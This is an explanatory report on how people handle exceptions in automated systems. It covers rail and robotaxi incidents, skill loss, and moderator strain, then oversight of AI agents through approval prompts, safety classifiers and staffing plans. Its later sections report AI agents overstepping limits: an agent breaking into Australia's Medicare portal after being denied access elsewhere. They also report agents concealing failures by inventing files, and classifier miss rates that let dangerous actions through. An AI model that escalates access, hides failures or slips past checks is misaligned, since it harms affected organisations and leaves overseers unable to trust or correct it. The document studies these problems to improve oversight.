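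The rules also let the state cut a company's fleet in a particular area, which would limit how many cars one event could stop. Companies must report when several of their vehicles become immobilised together, but a stop counts as an immobilisation only if a person has to retrieve or drive the vehicle. More than 96% of the stops in the blackout would therefore not have counted, however long they lasted.

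San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and test them with local agencies, in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that a company could handle an earthquake. A useful exercise would replay the requests from 20 December with twice as many cars and part of the phone network down, and measure how long the cars and the 911 dispatchers wait. It should start without warning, when the fewest agents are on duty.

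## Give the people called in the practice, information and authority to act

A fast response is useful only if the person responding can see the problem, knows what to do and has the authority to do it. On 10 March 2009, a trained controller and a trained agent on the Docklands Light Railway were dealing with a stopped train within half a minute, but it still derailed.

### The derailment at West India Quay

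Signalling failures had already forced the railway's staff to drive every train by hand for the first hour of service, with only 6 of the usual 30 running. From 07:33, a fault in the equipment that counts wheels kept making empty track near West India Quay look occupied. Each time, trains in the area braked automatically.

Just north of the station, two tracks merge at a set of points, which are movable rails that must be set for the track a train arrives on. RAIB reconstructed what happened there from recorded data.

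| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:15 | The points move to the correct position for a train from Bank with 80 passengers |
| 10:00:35 | After another false signal, the train brakes to a stop 68 metres before the points |
| 10:01:02 | The controller radios the agent. He tells him to drive into the station in emergency shunt mode, which has the least automatic protection, and to check the points and their indicator on the way |
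| 10:01:35 | The call ends. The controller has seen that the points are in the right position but has not locked them. He calls another stopped train |
| 10:01:43 | The agent sets off. At about the same moment the points move to suit the other track, and their indicator goes dark |
| 10:02:13 | The controller makes an emergency call to stop the train, which derails at that moment |

The train was moving at about 10 km/h and nobody was hurt. Another train left for the same junction 25 seconds later, but the automatic system stopped it 232 metres from the points.

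### What the controller could not see

The rules required the controller to lock the points before letting the agent move. He knew this and had passed a test on it the week before. He skipped the step because he thought the train was already standing on the section of track containing the points, in which case the system would have held them still. The train was actually one section further back.

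His screen could show which sections were occupied, but he had turned that option off to simplify the display, and no rule required him to turn it on during disruption. Earlier that morning, another train had stopped in what looked like the same place. That train really was on the section with the points, so the points stayed in position while it moved. RAIB thought this might have encouraged him to do the same.

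RAIB decided not to recommend that controllers always display occupied sections, because they don't need the information if they lock the points. But that reasoning relies on the step the controller missed. The display would have given him a second chance to notice his mistake.

Once the train set off, the controller had 30 seconds to catch the error. His screen ran 4 to 5 seconds late, and he was on a call to the other train. When he noticed the points, he had to end that call and dial again. RAIB concluded that this kind of distraction is unavoidable in a control room, and that controllers can't be expected to watch every train.

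There was a quicker way to stop a train. Six weeks later, on 23 April, a controller saw the same points move in front of another train in emergency shunt mode. He pressed a button that cut the power to the track, and the train stopped before reaching the points. A button like this saves the time it takes to dial, speak and wait for someone else to brake.

### 1,500 alarms in an hour

Between 09:00 and the derailment, the control system logged 1,500 alarms and classed 520 of them as high priority. That is one alarm every 2.5 seconds, and a high-priority one every 7 seconds. If each alarm took five seconds to read, reading them all would have taken the two controllers on duty the whole hour. They had no instructions on how to respond to any category of alarm.

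The controller coped by displaying only high-priority alarms about trains. This was understandable, but it hid the alarms about dark indicators, which the system classified as trackside equipment alarms.

The indicator beside the points should have changed from a white arrow to a red bar, but it went dark because a pin on the red lamp had corroded. Controllers used to give technicians a weekly list of failed lamps, but the practice faded during the summer of 2008 and had stopped by August. The technicians visited every six weeks, and their form had a single yes-or-no box for all the indicators at the points. Some lamps that failed in 2008 stayed dark for more than a year.

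Staff up to senior management did not see these lamps as critical to safety. The lamps aren't critical when the train drives itself, but they become critical when a person takes over, so a fixed priority for each type of alarm will be wrong in one mode or the other. Making every lamp alarm high priority would only have added to the 520.

When the train switched to manual driving, the system registered the change and released the automatic lock on the points. It could have combined these facts into a single warning that a manually driven train was approaching unlocked points, which would have been more useful than most of the other alarms.

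The controllers had also received no official notice of the 2 March software update, which made the points return automatically to the position for the other track whenever nothing held them in place. Some noticed the change, and one reported it as a fault, but the technicians had not heard about the update either and found nothing wrong. The controller on duty on 10 March had learned of the change from colleagues the day before. The night shift had also left a note about the points, which he was too busy to read.

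RAIB did not count the new function as a cause of the derailment, because another train requested the points a few seconds later and would have moved them anyway. But the function did matter on 23 April, when the controller had locked the points correctly. As the train crossed a boundary in the signalling system, the software cancelled the lock and the points moved. The supplier's documents described this behaviour, but no engineer at the railway's owner or operator had understood them, so the controllers' procedure did not allow for it.

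### An agent with plenty of practice

Bainbridge's argument about fading skills does not explain the agent's part in the accident. He had driven in emergency shunt mode about once a day during his year on the job, and he had been trained to stop at a dark indicator and check the position of the rails himself.

He did neither, and RAIB could not establish why. The indicator stood about 30 cm above the rails, on the outside of a tight bend, where drivers tend to look across the curve towards the platform. If he checked it before setting off, he would have seen a white arrow, which went out about two seconds after the train moved. The rails were visible from about 46 metres away. At 10 km/h, he had roughly 17 seconds to notice that they were in the wrong position, and could have stopped in time.

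His practice may have been the wrong kind. Someone who drives over points hundreds of times and nearly always finds them set correctly gets good at driving but gets little practice at spotting an error. The radiologists similarly missed more cancers when cancer was rare. This is only a guess about the agent, but a railway could test it by setting the points wrongly in one of every five simulator runs. The training material also concentrated on points where tracks divide rather than where they merge.

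### Which skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports on 16 airline pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 hours of flying, who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that guides manual flying turned off, yet as a group they still handled the controls fairly well. When they flew the arrival by hand from the basic instruments, they strayed off course in only one of 48 assignments.

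The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and when the researchers took it away, only one pilot completed the test without a significant error. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where they had to abandon the landing. Pilots whose minds wandered more often during the test also made more navigation errors.

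The researchers then introduced instrument faults without the warnings that normally identify them. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Seven pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instruments. They did no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

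Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so the study can't show how much skill each one had lost. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills and lost much of their ability to recall procedures and follow the state of the flight. Exception handlers need those last two abilities most, because each case starts with working out what is happening.

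Physical skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. The study did not assign pilots to long-haul or short-haul fleets, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap in accuracy.

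### What happens when AI help is taken away

Evidence on AI and skill loss is mixed, even for the same task. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues in which 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some before their clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths and some after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two three-month periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in the patients could explain part of the drop.

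Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They measured how often 13 doctors in Norway found a growth of at least 5 mm, across 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting change.

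This is reassuring but not conclusive. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%, which would matter to patients. All the doctors also went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss among the newer ones.

Experiments on simpler tasks have found that AI help can harm people's unaided performance within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people worked through fraction problems either alone or with an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. In the better-controlled of the two fraction experiments, which analyzed 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone.

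Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may be partly due to the people themselves rather than how they used it. The group without AI had just solved similar problems unaided, so the experiment probably measured missed practice more than the loss of an existing skill. Missed practice is a bigger concern for new recruits, as Bainbridge noted.

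*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports similar results for logic puzzles. People used help more when it cost less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. Its suggested remedies include asking people to try on their own first and giving them partial hints.

### How to plan refresher practice

As faults become rarer, attendants get less practice at driving manually. Suppose 200 attendants share ten manual drives a day, so each gets one about every 20 days. If engineers eliminate 90% of the faults, the gap grows to 200 days. Giving every attendant an hour a month in a simulator would take 2,400 hours a year, equivalent to one and a half full-time employees, plus trainers and equipment. The company could pay for this from what it saves on disruption.

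Practice sessions should include unfamiliar faults and runs where the right action is to stop. People who mainly check a machine's work also need to do some of that work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular exercises without AI for people who oversee AI agents. They also suggest planting errors and using the ones people miss to decide who needs a break, a change of task or retraining. They have not tested these proposals. *Flying the Needles* recommends giving long-haul pilots extra training or moving them more often between long-haul and short-haul flying. The moves would give them practice during normal work.

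### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame whoever was closest to the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator can be blamed for a system they had only limited control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

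One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and turned off the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun to replace them.

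Operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. Blame also depends on the operator's position, and the Therac-25 technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong.

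The Docklands derailment fits the idea only partly. RAIB's list of causes starts with the agent, who did not notice the points, and the controller, who did not lock them or stop the train in time. The list also includes the broken lamp, the alarms, the poor maintenance and the unresolved signalling fault, which the railway had known about since late 2008. RAIB does not assign blame, and it addressed all its recommendations to the companies.

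The two men also had more control than Elish's definition suggests. The controller could have locked the points with a simple command, and RAIB concluded that this would have prevented the derailment. The agent could have stopped the train. But the near miss on 23 April is strong evidence that their mistakes were not the whole problem. The controller that day followed the procedure and the points still moved, so replacing both men with more careful people would not have made the junction safe.

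### When individuals should answer for their mistakes

Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way. Passengers rely on staff for checks that nobody else will make. If a company excused every missed check because the system had other faults, the checks would soon lose their value. The Tempe operator worked with flawed software and poor supervision, but she also chose to stream a television show on her phone.

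A fair approach is to judge each action separately, by asking whether the person knew what to do and had the information, time and power to do it. The controller knew he had to lock the points and could have done so before ending the first call, so it is fair to hold him responsible for not doing so. It is much less fair to blame him for failing to notice the points move while he was helping another train. The agent had clear instructions and enough time to look at the rails, so he shares responsibility, although the dark indicator made his mistake more likely.

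The same test should apply to people further from the accident. An engineer at the operating company knew about the software change but left it off the list for the control room, judging that it would not affect procedures. Managers let the exchange of lamp reports lapse. They had more time to think than the controller, and their decisions affected every train that used the junction.

Discipline also gives people a reason to hide mistakes. The railway had no duty to report the near miss of 23 April, and RAIB learned of it informally almost three weeks later. A company that wants to hear about such events should protect staff who report honest errors, and punish only those who knowingly ignore a rule they could have followed.

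### The strain of handling only hard cases

When a machine handles the easy cases, the people who remain see more of the worst ones. Suppose a content moderator reviews 1,000 posts a day, 20 of them graphic. If a filter then removes harmless posts, the same moderator might review 300 posts a day, 90 of them graphic, which is more than four times as many graphic posts as before.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third scored at a level associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to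 other people's suffering.

The high response rate makes these figures more credible than those from an open online survey. However, they rely on moderators' own reports of how often content distressed them. Someone who is already struggling may find more posts distressing, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the harm the content caused.

Support services may help a little. Moderators who used them had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their overall distress was not significantly lower. Those who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure. A company should therefore keep counselling records away from managers, and tell staff that it does.

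*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators who were offered resilience training during paid working time. Their secondary trauma scores barely changed, while burnout rose slightly. But the study had no comparison group, and only 131 people remained at the last stage. If the worst affected left, the results would look too good. The researchers also work for TaskUs, which employs the moderators and provides the training.

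Altering the material moderators review can also help. Savio and colleagues cite studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings without making them less efficient. In another experiment, moderators saw cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, but the experienced ones reported more stress.

Rotation is a sensible response to the difference between daily and less frequent exposure, but little direct evidence supports it. A company with ten people handling graphic posts every day could instead have 50 people each do it one day a week. In the survey, weekly or monthly exposure was not linked to noticeably more distress than rarer exposure. But rotation would expose five times as many people, and each would get less practice at difficult decisions.

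The work people rotate into also matters. Half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved, so dealing with angry customers may not give moderators much rest. A company should ask staff which tasks they find easier, and track distress and error rates before and after changing the rota.

### A checklist for each post

Before relying on someone to handle exceptions, a company should write down what that person can see, change, stop and refuse. The table gives examples for five posts.

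| Post | See | Change | Stop | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train controller | Occupied sections, unlocked points, trains under manual control | Lock points, reroute trains | Cut the power with one button | To authorise a manual move before a colleague has checked the lock |
| Train attendant | The doors, the track ahead, a working indicator | Drive the train slowly | Apply the brakes | To pass a dark indicator |
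| Remote assistant | Live and earlier video, what the car has detected | The car's route | Keep the car waiting | To guess, by answering "can't tell" |
| Content moderator | The whole post and its context | The decision on the post | Hold the post while a specialist looks | More graphic material that day |
| Appeals reviewer | The content, the reasons and the user's account | Restore a post or an account | Suspend a penalty during the review | To uphold a decision without seeing the evidence |

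After the derailment, the Docklands operator introduced the second check listed in the controller's row. It takes extra time during a disruption, when controllers have the least to spare, so the railway has to allow for it in its staffing.

Managers need to test each entry under realistic conditions. They could ask an attendant to stop at a dark indicator in a simulator, or time how long a controller takes to cut the power while on a call. If the stop button needs a supervisor's password, they should run the test while the supervisor is away, for example at lunch.

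The right to refuse is the easiest to grant formally and then undermine. A moderator is unlikely to refuse to review graphic posts if it means losing a bonus. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage careful review, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the machine's work is approved. If a person can't stop or refuse an action, the company should give the decision and the responsibility for it to someone who can.

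## Apply the steps to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Before acting, many agents show a person an approval prompt, which is a request for permission. That person is in much the same position as the Docklands agent at the door button, because nothing happens until they press a key. The Docklands agent closes the doors once per stop, but someone working with a coding agent may answer dozens or even hundreds of prompts a day.

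### What people do with approval prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 out of 100 commands if 97 were harmless.

A better test is to plant a command that everyone should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

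Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, software that judges each action before the agent takes it. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so adding a person to the classifier would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers risked little because the code wasn't theirs, and people may be more careful with their own files. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. If so, fatigue explains only part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that interrupts people less is easier to sell. Even so, real users would have to be several times as vigilant as the testers to match the classifier on commands this obvious.

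Many users avoid some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and about half of the people who use it from the command line have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which can do almost anything. Before removing a prompt, a company should find out whether its staff still see it.

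The same habit may develop when people review an agent's finished work. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents. As people used the agents longer, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and reviewers left 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval fatigue could explain both changes, but the reviewers may also have learned which code to trust, or the code may have improved.

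### Experienced users approve automatically but interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

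Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. In Baum and Laux's terms, they change from a gate, without which the agent cannot act, to a switch that can stop the agent while it is acting.

Interruptions show that someone is paying attention, but they are weak evidence that this person would catch a harmful action. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

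This kind of monitoring works best when turns are short. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a person can easily watch. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, which replaces most prompts with the classifier. Few people will watch closely for that long, given what Mackworth found about the first half-hour.

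People also seem less involved in harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

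Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument applies Bainbridge's to agents and adds a step about training:

1. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than a person can study them. The person is usually also the user, who wants the task finished.
2. To keep up, the person uses shortcuts. Some experienced developers assume that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes the tests.
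3. The person does less of the underlying work, so they lose the skill needed to judge it. A beginner may never gain that skill.
4. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next agent harder to oversee.

The evidence for the second step is fairly good, and Anthropic's later experiment adds to it. The evidence for the third is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but it did not test whether they had become worse at catching an agent's errors. The fourth step is a reasonable prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential feedback loop and do not show it happening in a deployed agent.

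It is a position paper that draws on other people's research, so it can't show how quickly oversight declines or how many people are affected. To find out, researchers could follow two similar groups of reviewers for a year, one working mainly with agents and the other regularly doing the work by hand. They could then test both groups on the same planted errors.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorise while it works. The autonomy measurements partly support the objection, since users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. But adapting doesn't necessarily mean overseeing the agent well, since users can also adapt by switching off the prompts.

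Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers group related steps into one batch for review, use software for checks that need no judgement, and have people record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. They also suggest that employers look for signs that reviewers have stopped reading. Someone who spends 30 seconds on both a one-line change and a 400-line change is probably not checking the longer one. However, measuring review time is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff who know about it could leave the window open for longer.

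Existing figures support grouping steps more than any other remedy. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The 39% suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't show that they catch dangers, since they may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

### Ways to involve people less often

Developers have several alternatives to a prompt for every action, and many products combine them.

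**Confirmation for consequential actions.** Operator, an early web-browsing agent from OpenAI, asked the user to confirm actions with real-world effects, such as placing an order. It required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and it refused some high-risk tasks. Singapore's framework for agents recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and wherever the user has set a limit. Confirmation works only if someone has decided in advance which actions are consequential and the software recognises them.

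Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a developer choose between simple confirmation and return of control, which hands the action back to a person who can change the details or add information. If an agent proposes a $500 refund for a $50 item, simple confirmation only lets the person approve or reject it, while return of control lets them correct the amount. Return of control takes longer, so it suits cases where the agent is often nearly right.

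Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops are to get approval. These questions can prevent a misunderstanding early, but they depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

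**Automatic checks.** Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier decides what to let through:

1. Reading and searching files need no check. Nor do edits inside the project folder, because developers can review them and restore earlier versions.
2. A fast filter examines everything else and blocks when in doubt. It wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions.
3. A slower check looks again at what the filter flagged, which cuts the false alarms to 0.4%.
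4. If the action stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over the approvals. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the software ends the run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence whether it approves a command.

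The slower check greatly reduces false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the fast filter alone missed 6.6%, while the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it counted a vague request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the code's history.

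Repeated attempts also increase the risk. If an agent tried three equally dangerous versions of an action, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be a 43% chance that at least one did. The real risk should usually be lower, because the agent is told to find a safer way and similar attempts are likely to fail for the same reason. But a limit on blocked actions doesn't stop an attempt that gets through.

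The classifier may do much worse when requests are vague. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios, in which auto mode failed to block 115 (81%) of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Some of these were file edits that skip the classifier by design, but the miss rate was still 70% among the types of action it examines. The test used an older model and deliberately created difficult cases, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work. Still, a company can't assume that the 89% from the tester experiment applies to its own agents, and it needs to measure the share on its own tasks.

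Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its engineers describe auto mode as better for people who would otherwise turn off the checks, but arguably worse for those who read every prompt carefully.

### Where trains and cars are a poor guide

Exception handling works for a robotaxi when the car can stop safely, detect that it needs help and wait for an answer. An AI agent may be unable to do any of these.

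Stopping halfway through a task can be worse than finishing it or never starting. Suppose an agent moves customer records to a new database by deleting each old record before writing the new one. If it pauses for approval between the two steps, one customer's record is in neither database. If it pauses halfway through the list, the customers are split between the two databases. Ending an unattended run stops the agent but doesn't repair what it has already changed.

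The remedy is to create a safe waiting state before the work begins. The agent can copy all the records, check the copies and only then ask for permission to delete the originals. For other tasks, developers can group the steps into units that a person can reverse together. Software projects often have this protection because they keep earlier versions of every file. Payments and emails lack it, so the agent should wait before sending them.

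Conditions can also change while an AI agent waits for approval. If a person approves a price change six hours after the agent requested it, the stock level or exchange rate may have changed. Waymo's software checks a human agent's advice against the current scene before acting, and an AI agent should likewise check that the facts behind an approval still hold.

The second difference is that an agent may not report a problem even when it has clearly met one, so the people who handle exceptions never see the failure.

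Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or using a different source from the one requested. This is worse than the slow leak in Bainbridge's tank, where the gauge showed the true level, because a reviewer who relies on the agent's summary may be reading a false account. The reviewer needs a log that the agent can't alter and software that compares the log with the summary. An organisation can also test whether the agent reports failure by giving it an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file.

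Finally, the people an agent affects may not know it exists. A train passenger can look for an attendant, and a social media user can see that a post is gone. But someone whose data an agent has copied, or whose job application it has put at the bottom of a list, may not realize they have anything to complain about.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

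| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible, Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness is real | 88 |
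| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

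When its attempt at the first site failed, the agent looked for another way to get access. The failure was a natural point to escalate instead. An agent that is denied access during ordinary research should report that the data is unavailable or ask whether anyone can get permission.

An approval prompt was not a realistic safeguard. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the incident occurred during internal training and evaluation, and the company later reviewed billions of such runs. Approving just one billion runs at 30 seconds each would take about 8.3 million hours, or more than 5,000 employees working for a year. At that scale, automatic limits on what an agent can reach have to come first. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's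 public products.

The review of past runs did find a silent failure, but it took almost eight weeks. OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell Services Australia, and wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, describes the choice of address as part of a bungled response. Services Australia could not have appealed during those weeks because it didn't know anything had happened.

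Some of the delay was on the Australian side. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and senior officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. But most of the delay, 83 days, came before the email. OpenAI apologised for the incident and its response, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had been open and constructive since the breach came to light.

A company whose agents can reach other people's systems therefore needs a service role for outsiders. Someone should have the job of finding the right contact at an affected organisation, phoning them and confirming that they have understood. A deadline for making contact would help too. If OpenAI had set itself a limit of three days after documenting the incident, Services Australia would have heard about it by mid-August.

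### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
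- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar

The article does not generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A company could therefore comply by combining monitoring, referral and audit, provided that its staff can do what the list describes. Someone who answers 120 prompts an hour would struggle to interpret each output correctly. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules contain little on whether overseers can realistically meet them.

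Article 14 covers only the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's credit. An agent that edits a company's website would usually fall outside it, but could be covered if the company used it to rank applicants. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date by up to 16 months for most of them, so a company should check the current date for its type of system.

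Being able to stop an AI agent is different from being able to reverse its actions. A stop button prevents the next action but can't recall an email the agent has already sent. Effective oversight of an irreversible action has to happen before the agent takes it.

### A staffing plan for 10,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, from looking up orders to issuing refunds. The company could have a person approve every action, or it could combine referrals, random audits and appeals.

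| Work | Cases a day | Time per case | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve every action** | 10,000 | 30 seconds | **83.3** |
| Handle referred actions (2%) | 200 | 5 minutes | 16.7 |
| Audit random actions | 100 | 5 minutes | 8.3 |
| Hear appeals | 50 | 15 minutes | 12.5 |
| **Total for the mixed plan** | 350 | | **37.5** |

If the agents run every day and each employee works 1,600 hours a year, approving everything takes 19 people and the mixed plan takes about 9. The mixed plan also allows ten times as long for each referred case.

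A reviewer who approves everything reaches 50 prompts in 25 minutes. By that point in Anthropic's experiment, the testers' refusal rate had fallen to about 5%. Full-time reviewers with training and breaks might do better, but they would also see thousands of harmless actions a week.

The number of harmful actions each plan stops depends on how good the filter and the reviewers are. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 actions are harmful and that reviewers miss 12% of the harmful actions referred to them, which was the radiologists' miss rate when cancer was common.

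| Plan | Share of harmful actions found | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all, with reviewers like Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 7 |
| Approve all, with much better reviewers | 70% | 35 |
| Mixed plan, with a filter that refers 83% | 73% | 37 |
| Mixed plan, with a filter that refers 19% | 17% | 8 |

The 83% is from Anthropic's 52 real cases, and the 19% is from the stress test. With the better filter, the mixed plan stops slightly more harm than very good reviewers who look at everything, using less than half the hours. With the worse filter, it stops about as little harm as inattentive reviewers do, so the company has to measure its own filter before choosing.

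Two hundred referrals should be enough for a filter like Anthropic's. It would flag about 41 of the harmful actions and, with a 0.4% false alarm rate, about 40 harmless ones. That leaves about 120 referrals for actions that always go to a person. The company could catch more by referring everything the fast filter flags, but that would add about 850 harmless actions a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 71 hours, more than the 46 hours a day that the mixed plan saves.

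### What the cheaper plan can miss

The better filter still misses 8 or 9 harmful actions a day among the 9,800 that nobody reviews. A daily audit of 100 of those 9,800 actions finds a harmful one about every 12 days. With the worse filter, which misses about 40 a day, the audit finds one every two or three days. The audit therefore exposes a bad filter quickly but finds rare errors slowly. A fault that causes one harmful action a day would take about 98 days on average to find, longer than it took Australia to learn of the Medicare breach.

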